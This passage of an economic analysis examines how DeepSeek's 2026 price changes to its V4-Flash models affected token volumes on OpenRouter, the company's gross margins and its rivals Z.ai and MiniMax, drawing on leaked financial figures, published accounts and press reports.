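| 17–23 August | 0731 only | 11.6 trillion | 12% | 1.9 trillion |
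| 24–30 August | 0731 only | 12.3 trillion | 11% | 2.4 trillion |
| 5–11 October | V4.1-Flash | 41 trillion | 24% | 7.5 trillion |
| 19–25 October | V4.1-Flash, both versions | 51.6 trillion | 27% | 10.6 trillion |
| 16–22 November | V4.1-Flash, both versions | 80.4 trillion | 38% | 12.7 trillion |

Other companies served most of these tokens. In the first full week after the release, use of V4-Flash on OpenRouter grew by about 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's own servers handled only 0.3 trillion of that increase, and other hosts running the published weights handled the rest.

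### Did customers stay when prices rose?

Customers mostly kept using the model, but many stopped using it through DeepSeek's servers. V4-Flash-0731 was in first place for the second week running when the new prices took effect on 17 August, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国AI大模型调用量连续16周领跑* (2026). It stayed first in the week after the price rise, and its use grew another 6% the week after that.

Over the same period, the number of tokens DeepSeek itself served through OpenRouter fell by 48%, from 3.7 trillion in the last week at the old prices to 1.9 trillion in the first week at the new ones. Some customers may have hurried to finish large jobs before the price change, which would exaggerate the drop. Compared with the first full week of August, the drop was 35%. The rankings don't show this loss because they count all tokens for DeepSeek's model, whichever company runs it.

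The drop probably overstates how many of DeepSeek's direct customers left, because Vantage's figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter. OpenRouter can pass a request to a cheaper host without the customer doing anything, whereas a company with a DeepSeek account has to open a new account elsewhere and change its software.

If DeepSeek was short of chips, as it appeared to be, the result may have suited it. Vantage estimates that OpenRouter's customers spent about $182,000 on DeepSeek's servers in the week before the rise and $211,000 in the week after, for half as many tokens. They spent about $167,000 the following week. These dollar estimates are rough. Those for late July fall by four fifths overnight, although neither DeepSeek's prices nor its traffic changed much.

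V4-Flash gradually lost ground to other models. In the last week of August it fell to second place behind Z.ai's free "Ox Alpha", which processed 15.7 trillion tokens. 每日经济新闻 reported that the V4-Pro preview dropped out of the ranking that week. Some of its users had probably moved to the official version. Tencent's new Hy4 preview led in early September.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most. Its weekly use rose from 1.95 trillion tokens in the week of its 80% price cut to 18.2 trillion in the week of 7 to 13 September, when it ranked first and V4-Flash-0731 ranked fourth. Luna was cheaper than V4-Flash-0731 during Beijing's peak hours, and its rise suggests that customers of the cheapest models will readily switch between Chinese and American ones. Part of Luna's growth came from new demand, as total use of OpenRouter almost doubled between early August and mid-September.

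### After the September cut

On 9 September, the last full day at the August prices, DeepSeek's servers handled 191 billion tokens for OpenRouter's customers. The next day, when V4.1-Flash went on sale at lower prices, they handled 526 billion. In the week of 14 to 20 September they handled 5.1 trillion, more than before the August price rise. The price cut and the better model arrived together, so these figures can't show how much of the increase was due to price. V4.1-Flash was also harder for other companies to host, which may have helped DeepSeek keep customers on its own servers.

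V4.1-Flash took almost a month to reach first place on OpenRouter. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that it processed 41 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, 60% more than the week before. The October version, V4.1-Flash-1017, then took the lead and kept it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*, reported that this version reached 100 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November. That was a record for any model on OpenRouter and nearly 40% of the platform's tokens.

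The following week its use fell to 85.9 trillion tokens, still more than the next nine models combined. Use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grew by 40% that week, to 9.21 trillion.

DeepSeek itself still handled only a minority of this traffic. In the week of 16 to 22 November, its servers processed at most 16% of the tokens for V4.1-Flash. Its share then grew quickly, and on 27 November it served 6.2 trillion tokens, up from an average of 1.8 trillion a day the week before. By the end of the year, DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter was far larger than any share it had lost there, but the hosts that run its models for other companies had most of the business.

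### Share of tokens and share of spending

Vantage estimates that customers of DeepSeek's own servers paid an average of 1.3 cents per million tokens for V4.1-Flash-1017 on 27 November, because 98.6% of their input was cached. At that rate, the record 100 trillion tokens would have cost about $1.3 million. Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion tokens in the same week, about a fifteenth as many. If its price was the same as Opus 5's in September and its users had the same mix of tokens, they would have spent about $5.9 million, more than four times as much.

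OpenRouter's spending data are consistent with this. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) breaks down spending on coding, which accounted for 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of coding spending, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 6.4%. V4.1-Flash-1017 came sixth with 5.2%, in a week when it processed 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter.

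The OpenRouter marketplace takes a fee of about 5% of what customers spend, and its income per token has fallen by about 60% as they moved to cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's second place shows that a Chinese model can earn a large share of spending if developers think it is worth a higher price. DeepSeek's gains were mainly in volume. 第一财经 attributes this pattern to companies still paying for the best models when mistakes are expensive, while sending the much larger amount of routine work to cheap ones.

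### American companies and Chinese models

By early June, hobbyists on OpenRouter were sending DeepSeek nearly a third of their tokens, but AI companies and large organisations there were also using it much more than in January. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities quoted by Yicai Global, had learned from overseas investors that some of the world's leading technology companies were considering Chinese open models for their own work. Xiong thought the trend had sped up in May and June, before the official V4-Flash came out.

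OpenRouter cites a Wall Street Journal report that start-ups and large technology companies were combining several models to avoid premium prices. Sacra describes developers replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks, and reports that use of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August. Software that picks a model for each request has become a standard feature in products from American companies such as Vercel, Cursor and Databricks.

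This evidence is indirect, because software that can choose among models doesn't always choose a Chinese one, and OpenRouter doesn't separate American customers from others in its figures for AI companies and large organisations.

Companies can also run DeepSeek's open models on their own machines or rent them from an American host. DeepSeek earns nothing in either case, and use on a company's own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

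## What the price war did to margins

By late 2026 DeepSeek's models processed far more tokens on OpenRouter than any other company's, but customers paid very little for each one. Leaked figures suggest that even at its lowest prices, DeepSeek kept most of its API revenue after paying to serve the models. Its listed rivals had thinner margins and much larger losses.

### What decides the gross margin

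A provider pays for its chips by the hour, whether it rents them or buys them and spreads the cost over several years. Its customers pay by the token. The gross margin is therefore

gross margin = 1 − machine cost per hour / (tokens per hour when full × share of capacity in use × average revenue per token)

Average revenue per token depends on the mix of tokens as well as on list prices. At V4-Flash's July prices, the standard session brought in 1.9 cents per million tokens. It would have brought in 14.1 cents with no cached input and only 0.7 cents with 99% cached. Cached tokens also need far less computing, so a heavily cached session may be no less profitable.

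To deliver text faster to each customer, a provider has to put fewer customers on each chip, so the machine processes fewer tokens in total and each token costs more. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, serving V4-Pro to agents on Nvidia's GB300 racks cost 0.8 cents per million tokens when each user received 103 tokens per second, 2.9 cents at 168 and 11 cents at 234. The cost per token was almost 14 times as high at the fastest of these speeds as at the slowest, though the text arrived only 2.3 times as fast.

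Software also affects the cost of running a model. SemiAnalysis found that engineers made V4 run more than 100 times as fast on AMD's chips within 26 days of its launch. Most of that gain came from fixing very poor initial performance, but it shows that two companies with the same chips can have very different costs.

The effect of a price cut on margins depends on how much of the machines' capacity is in use. Suppose a machine can process one billion tokens an hour and costs $10 an hour whether busy or idle, leaving out the extra electricity it uses when busy. Suppose also that a 25% price cut doubles demand. These numbers are invented.

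| Company | Capacity in use | Revenue per million tokens | Revenue per hour | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, before the cut | 40% | 2.0 cents | $8 | −$2 |
| Quiet, after the cut | 80% | 1.5 cents | $12 | $2 |
| Busy, before the cut | 80% | 2.0 cents | $16 | $6 |
| Busy, after the cut | 100% | 1.5 cents | $15 | $5 |

The quiet company goes from a loss to a profit because its extra tokens cost it nothing. The busy company has only a fifth of its capacity left to sell, so it earns less and has to turn customers away. If it rented a second machine to serve everyone, its profit would fall further, to $4.

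During the day, DeepSeek resembled the busy company. 东方财富's *DeepSeek API今起正式调价 最高涨幅达1100%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's service failed on four days in May, after the number of users grew by 66.7% and computing capacity by only 8.3%. Extra daytime customers at those prices could add little revenue. Even in quiet hours, serving customers took up chips that DeepSeek could use to train new models.

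### The 545% profit of March 2025

DeepSeek published its own estimate of this margin in March 2025, covering one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. According to The Decoder, the service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which made the day's cost $87,072.

The servers read 608 billion tokens that day, 56% of them cached, and wrote 168 billion. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives R1's prices per million tokens as $0.14 for cached input, $0.55 for uncached input and $2.19 for output. If DeepSeek had charged those prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027:

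profit over cost = ($562,027 − $87,072) / $87,072 = 545%

This is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%, a less startling number for the same result.

DeepSeek never earned that much. It charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night and let people use its app and website for free. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) added that the calculation did not seem to include the cost of research or training. The estimate was still useful for judging running costs, because DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips.

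### DeepSeek's margins in 2026

Much better figures leaked during DeepSeek's fundraising. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported revenue of about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for the first seven months of 2026, citing two people who knew the company's finances. DeepSeek's net loss was about 715 million yuan, compared with 935 million in all of 2025.

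The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gives DeepSeek's gross margins from the same report as 82.9% on its API and 44.6% overall. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, and Anthropic expected 63% for the full year.

The free chatbot probably explains most of the gap between DeepSeek's two margins. According to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, nearly all of the company's revenue comes from the API, and the chatbot has no advertising or subscriptions. If all 475 million yuan of revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost about 81 million. Total serving costs were about 263 million, so DeepSeek would have spent the other 182 million or so on free users, more than twice what it spent on paying customers.

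An earlier leak, in July, covered only the V4 models, and reports of it give different gross margins. 张's July report, *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元*, puts the margin at more than 50%, while PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* puts it at 70% to 80%. Both cite the same reporting by The Information and attribute the margin to DeepSeek handling more requests with fewer chips.

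None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and DeepSeek was raising money at the time, so its insiders had a reason to release flattering numbers. The API margin also depends on how DeepSeek divides the cost of its chips between customers and research. More than 70% of its computing capacity went to training, according to 张, so a small shift in that division could greatly change the apparent cost of the API. But API costs would have to be almost six times as high as reported to reduce the 82.9% margin to zero.

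### Was the July price below cost?

DeepSeek is unlikely to have lost money on V4-Flash. The leaked API margin doesn't rule it out, because it covers seven months and several models, and profits on the others could have offset a loss. But even if the other models had cost nothing to serve, a loss-making V4-Flash could have brought in at most 17.1% of API revenue without pulling the average margin below 82.9%.

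V4-Flash's actual share of revenue was probably much higher. In late July, OpenRouter's customers used about twice as many tokens of V4-Flash as of V4-Pro, and the standard session cost 2.9 times as much on V4-Pro. If the mix of tokens was the same on both models, V4-Flash would account for about 41% of their combined revenue. Most of the seven months' revenue also came after the April price cuts. At the July run rate of $400 million to $500 million a year, DeepSeek earned around half of its seven-month total in that month.

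As a separate check, the 2025 disclosure reports that one server, rented at $16 an hour, generated 14,800 tokens per second, which works out to 30 cents per million output tokens. It processed 73,700 input tokens per second. If 56% of those came from the cache at no cost, uncached input cost about 14 cents per million. Scaling these costs by the ratio of active parameters per token, 13 billion for V4-Flash to 37 billion for R1, gives a rough estimate for V4-Flash.

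| Kind of token | R1's cost per million, 2025 | V4-Flash's cost, scaled | V4-Flash's price, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $0.14 | $0.05 | $0.14 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.11 | $0.28 |

If DeepSeek sold cached input at cost, its gross margin on the standard session would be about 56%. If chips cost $4 an hour instead of $2, the margin would still be about 26%. These estimates ignore V4's smaller cache and faster writing, which lower the cost, and idle time, which raises it.

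Independent tests of V4-Pro also suggest that V4-Flash was priced above cost, though only on newer chips than Chinese companies can legally buy. At the slowest of the three speeds that SemiAnalysis tested, V4-Pro cost 0.8 cents per million tokens to run. V4-Flash needs about a quarter of V4-Pro's computation and 70% of its cache, so it might cost between 0.2 and 0.6 cents. At its July price, V4-Flash earned 1.9 cents per million tokens for the standard session and 0.7 cents for one with 99% of its input cached. At the two higher speeds, a heavily cached session could easily have lost money.

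V4-Pro's lowest output cost on the same racks was 15.6 cents per million tokens, according to The Context (2026), a website that summarised SemiAnalysis's earlier tests. DeepSeek charged 87 cents per million tokens for V4-Pro's output in July.

Other companies that host V4-Flash have no research to pay for, so their prices are another clue to what the model costs to run. CloudPrice's *DeepSeek V4 731 Flash* lists Together AI at DeepSeek's July prices of $0.14 per million tokens for uncached input and $0.28 for output, and Weights & Biases at a cent less for each. Hosts are unlikely to keep selling at those prices if every token loses money, although some may accept a loss to attract customers. However, the two companies charged 3 and 5 cents for cached input, more than ten times DeepSeek's price. DeepSeek's cached input price is therefore the most likely to have been below cost, even if the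 session as a whole was profitable.

Umans, a smaller host, reported that it charged $0.14 per million input tokens and that a fully loaded server handled 95,000 tokens per second. If all of those tokens were uncached input, the server would earn about $48 an hour. That is about $6 for each of its eight chips, three times the hourly rent DeepSeek assumed in 2025. Earning that much depends on keeping the server full, which is hard for a company with few customers.

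Spheron's *DeepSeek API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* (2026) makes the same point from the customer's side. Spheron rents out chips, so it would profit if more companies ran models themselves. Yet it found that self-hosting cost less than DeepSeek's July prices only at hundreds of millions of tokens a day, and sometimes billions. For leading American models, the threshold was between 16 million and 108 million tokens a day.

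Most of the evidence suggests that the July price was well above the cost of serving the model, and the price cannot be shown to have been below cost. An industry insider told Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone. If the leaked margin is even roughly right, the insider was wrong, because all serving costs, including chips and electricity, came to about 17% of API revenue.

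The price did not cover the cost of research, staff and training. In the first seven months of the year, DeepSeek had about 212 million yuan left after serving costs, and its other costs were more than four times that.

### What DeepSeek spent, and who paid for it

DeepSeek was using far more money than its net loss suggests. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026) cites a further report by The Information that the company spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including renting servers and buying chips, in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 spending was 23 times DeepSeek's revenue. Much of it must have gone on equipment whose cost will appear in later years' accounts, since the company's revenue and loss together imply expenses of only about 1.2 billion yuan.

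Investors were eager to fund this. DeepSeek's first outside round, in June, valued it at about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Sacra. A month later, Reuters' *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation ahead* (2026) reported plans for a second round at about 500 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had completed that round in October and raised nearly twice its original target. Sacra gives the new valuation as $90 billion. The company could list in Shanghai early in 2027.

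$15 billion would pay for more than five years of infrastructure spending at the pace of early 2026. DeepSeek's investors also had little power to demand quick profits. Most first-round investors had no votes, held their stakes through a partnership that Liang controls, and could not sell for five years. Liang told investors at a September meeting that raising revenue was not a priority, 张 reported.

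Revenue still rose, to an annual rate of more than $1 billion from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to Liang at the same meeting. He also said the August price rise had not driven customers away. With constant traffic, that rise would have made the standard session on V4-Flash 2.2 times as expensive, enough to double revenue without any growth in use. This is consistent with Liang's claim about customers overall, but some clearly did leave DeepSeek's own servers, where traffic from OpenRouter halved in the first week.

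If costs per token stayed the same, a 2.2-fold price increase would have raised an API margin of 82.9% to about 92%. The September price cut reversed part of that gain. Even $1 billion a year, about 6.7 billion yuan, was well below what DeepSeek had spent on infrastructure in seven months.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax have to publish their accounts, so their figures are more reliable than the leaks about DeepSeek. The accounts cover January to June 2026, a period that includes DeepSeek's April and May price cuts but not the official release of V4-Flash. Z.ai's figures come mainly from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and MiniMax's from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

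| | DeepSeek, January–July | Z.ai, January–June | MiniMax, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $117 million (about 785 million yuan) |
| Growth on a year earlier | no figure | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin, whole company | 44.6% | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin, API | 82.9% | 24.6% | no figure |
| Research and development | no figure | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
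| Net loss | 715 million yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax both improved their margins on selling models during the first round of price cuts. Z.ai's API margin rose from −0.4% a year earlier to 24.6%, while its API revenue grew from 29 million to 825 million yuan. Its overall margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%, mainly because the API replaced the more profitable business of installing models on customers' own machines. The margin on those installations also fell. MiniMax's overall margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9%, which it attributed to more efficient infrastructure.

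Z.ai achieved this while raising prices. When it published its results on 31 August, its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, and its cost per token had fallen by about 80%. Together, those changes would cut serving costs to about a tenth of their former share of revenue. A margin of 24.6% looks far too low for a cut that large, so much of the improvement probably came late in the half-year or after it. Z.ai may also have based its price and cost figures on different mixes of tokens.

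Margins improved at both companies, but their losses, adjusted for items such as share-based pay, still grew. Z.ai's adjusted loss rose from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan, and MiniMax's more than doubled to $293 million. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts the increase in Z.ai's gross profit at about 160 million yuan and the increase in its research spending at about 540 million. The losses shrank relative to revenue. Z.ai lost 2.1 yuan for every yuan of revenue, down from 9.2. 钛媒体's *MiniMax's Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026) reports that MiniMax's adjusted loss fell from about 456% of revenue to 251%.

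August is the first month that could show an effect of V4-Flash-0731, and sales did not collapse at either Z.ai or MiniMax. Z.ai multiplied its August revenue by 12 to get an annual rate of $1.6 billion, 60% more than in early July. Its August revenue nearly matched its revenue for the whole first half of the year. MiniMax put its annual rate at over $800 million in August, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). The rate had been $150 million in February.

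These figures come from managers and measure revenue, not profit. Multiplying a good month's revenue by 12 can also overstate the year's total. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and DeepSeek raised its prices a few days later. Without competition from DeepSeek, both companies might have grown faster or charged more. The figures do rule out a sudden loss of customers to V4-Flash.

### Companies that can afford to wait

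Z.ai and MiniMax depend on selling models and on patient investors, while their largest competitors have profits from other businesses. 东方财富 reported that Tencent spent 52.78 billion yuan on equipment and other long-term assets in the second quarter of 2026, 176% more than a year earlier. Its spending that quarter was 55 times Z.ai's revenue for half a year.

Even Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative, at −13.8 billion yuan. Without advance payments for AI computing it would have been 37.6 billion yuan, so the rest of the company was still producing plenty of cash. Tencent's president, Liu Chiping (also known as Martin Lau), planned to use the new chips first for Tencent's own models and then for applications, and to rent out the remaining capacity. A fall in the price of model access would hurt Tencent less than a specialist because Tencent could earn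 money from the same chips in other ways.

Sacra notes that Alibaba can also subsidise its models through its cloud business and sell them together with storage and computing. ByteDance goes further and includes DeepSeek-V4 in a coding subscription alongside its own model and those of Z.ai and Moonshot, so it can earn money whichever model subscribers prefer.

A price war over models can benefit a cloud company, since cheaper models encourage customers to use more computing. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had all raised the prices of AI computing products before DeepSeek's August increase, according to 东方财富. Low model prices and rising computing prices together endanger a model specialist that rents its chips.

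The specialists were not short of money yet. In July, Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares, enough to cover almost seven years of adjusted losses at the early 2026 rate. High share prices let it finance a long period of losses, much as Tencent can with income from its games business. But investors can withdraw their support much faster than Tencent is likely to lose its games income, and by the end of August Z.ai's shares had fallen about 60% from their June peak.

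### Do cheap models destroy profits?

The idea of a DeepSeek "death zone" reflects the pessimistic view that a cheap, capable model makes everyone else's models unprofitable. According to the Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, competitors had to beat DeepSeek on price or clearly surpass it in capability. DeepSeek could suffer in the same way. 黄 argued that price cuts by OpenAI, Alibaba and Tencent were quickly removing DeepSeek's main advantage.

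Margins in 2026 do not yet show damage from the price war. Z.ai's and MiniMax's margins rose, and Anthropic expected its own to climb from 40% to 63%. But a company that avoids competing on price can protect its margin and still miss out on customers that lower prices would have won. The forecasts and half-year accounts also mostly predate the autumn's cheapest models, such as GPT-6 Luna.

A more hopeful view is that lower prices increase use enough to pay for themselves. MiniMax is the clearest example of a company planning on this. Its founder, Yan Junjie, wanted the next model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. MiniMax would then cut prices, attract more users and still improve its gross margin. If costs fell by two-thirds and prices by half, a gross margin of 17.9% would become 45%, and gross profit per token would rise by about a quarter even before any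 increase in use.

The plan works because costs fall faster than prices. Without those savings, a price cut has to bring in much more use. After DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, use had to quadruple just to keep revenue constant. Use grew enormously in the following months, but customers were also getting new models and building more agents. Z.ai's case shows how little prices explained growth in use during this period. Use of its API grew by 400% in the first quarter despite the 83% price rise, according to 东方财富.

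In a report of 16 August, the American bank JPMorgan argued that companies with the most capable models would still be able to set their own prices. According to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek定价灵活性 API提价改变竞争格局* (2026), the bank preferred Z.ai to MiniMax. It attributed Z.ai's strength to the improvement in GLM-5.3, and thought MiniMax benefited mainly from DeepSeek's price increase. JPMorgan rated Z.ai "overweight", meaning that investors should hold more of its shares than usual, and raised its target for the share price from HK$1,600 to HK$1,800. It rated MiniMax "neutral" and raised that target from HK$160 to HK$260, below the HK$293 at which the shares traded two days later.

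On the results call, Z.ai's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors that the price of any given level of intelligence would keep falling, but that companies could still charge more for models that do new kinds of work, Yicai reported. Z.ai's higher prices and improving API margin support the second claim.

DeepSeek's figures complicate JPMorgan's argument. It had the lowest prices of the three companies and by far the highest reported API margin, because its costs were even lower. A company can raise its prices if its model is capable enough, or profit from low prices if its model is efficient enough. Companies with neither advantage are in the weakest position, and JPMorgan thought MiniMax had yet to prove it had either.

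### Involution, subsidies and regulators

China's government uses the term *neijuan*, or involution, for price competition in which companies keep undercutting one another until nobody profits. Semafor reported on 3 August that Beijing had warned technology companies against it, after similar competition had driven down the prices of solar panels and electric cars.

The same government also subsidises the AI industry's computing and energy, which experts cited by Semafor say drives involution by keeping unprofitable companies solvent. Subsidies lower the hourly cost of a machine, so a company can report a positive gross margin at a price that would not cover the full cost. If DeepSeek received such support, subsidies would account for part of its 82.9% API margin, but the margin would still be about 66% if its serving costs were twice as high.

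China's national AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first outside funding round and, according to Sacra, was exempt from the five-year ban on selling shares. The state therefore benefits if DeepSeek's profits rise, but its subsidies help the rivals that hold prices down.

No regulator is publicly known to have ordered, blocked or punished any change in model prices in 2026. DeepSeek attributed its August increase to the allocation of computing resources, and the chip shortage is enough to explain it without official pressure. A case that DeepSeek's July price was below cost would also have been hard to make.

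The brokerage Hualong Securities, quoted by 东方财富, said DeepSeek's price rise had ended a year of low-price involution in Chinese AI models. DeepSeek cut its prices again within four weeks. All three specialists earned a gross profit on their sales in the first half of 2026 but lost money after research costs, so whether "involution" is the right word depends on the measure of profit.
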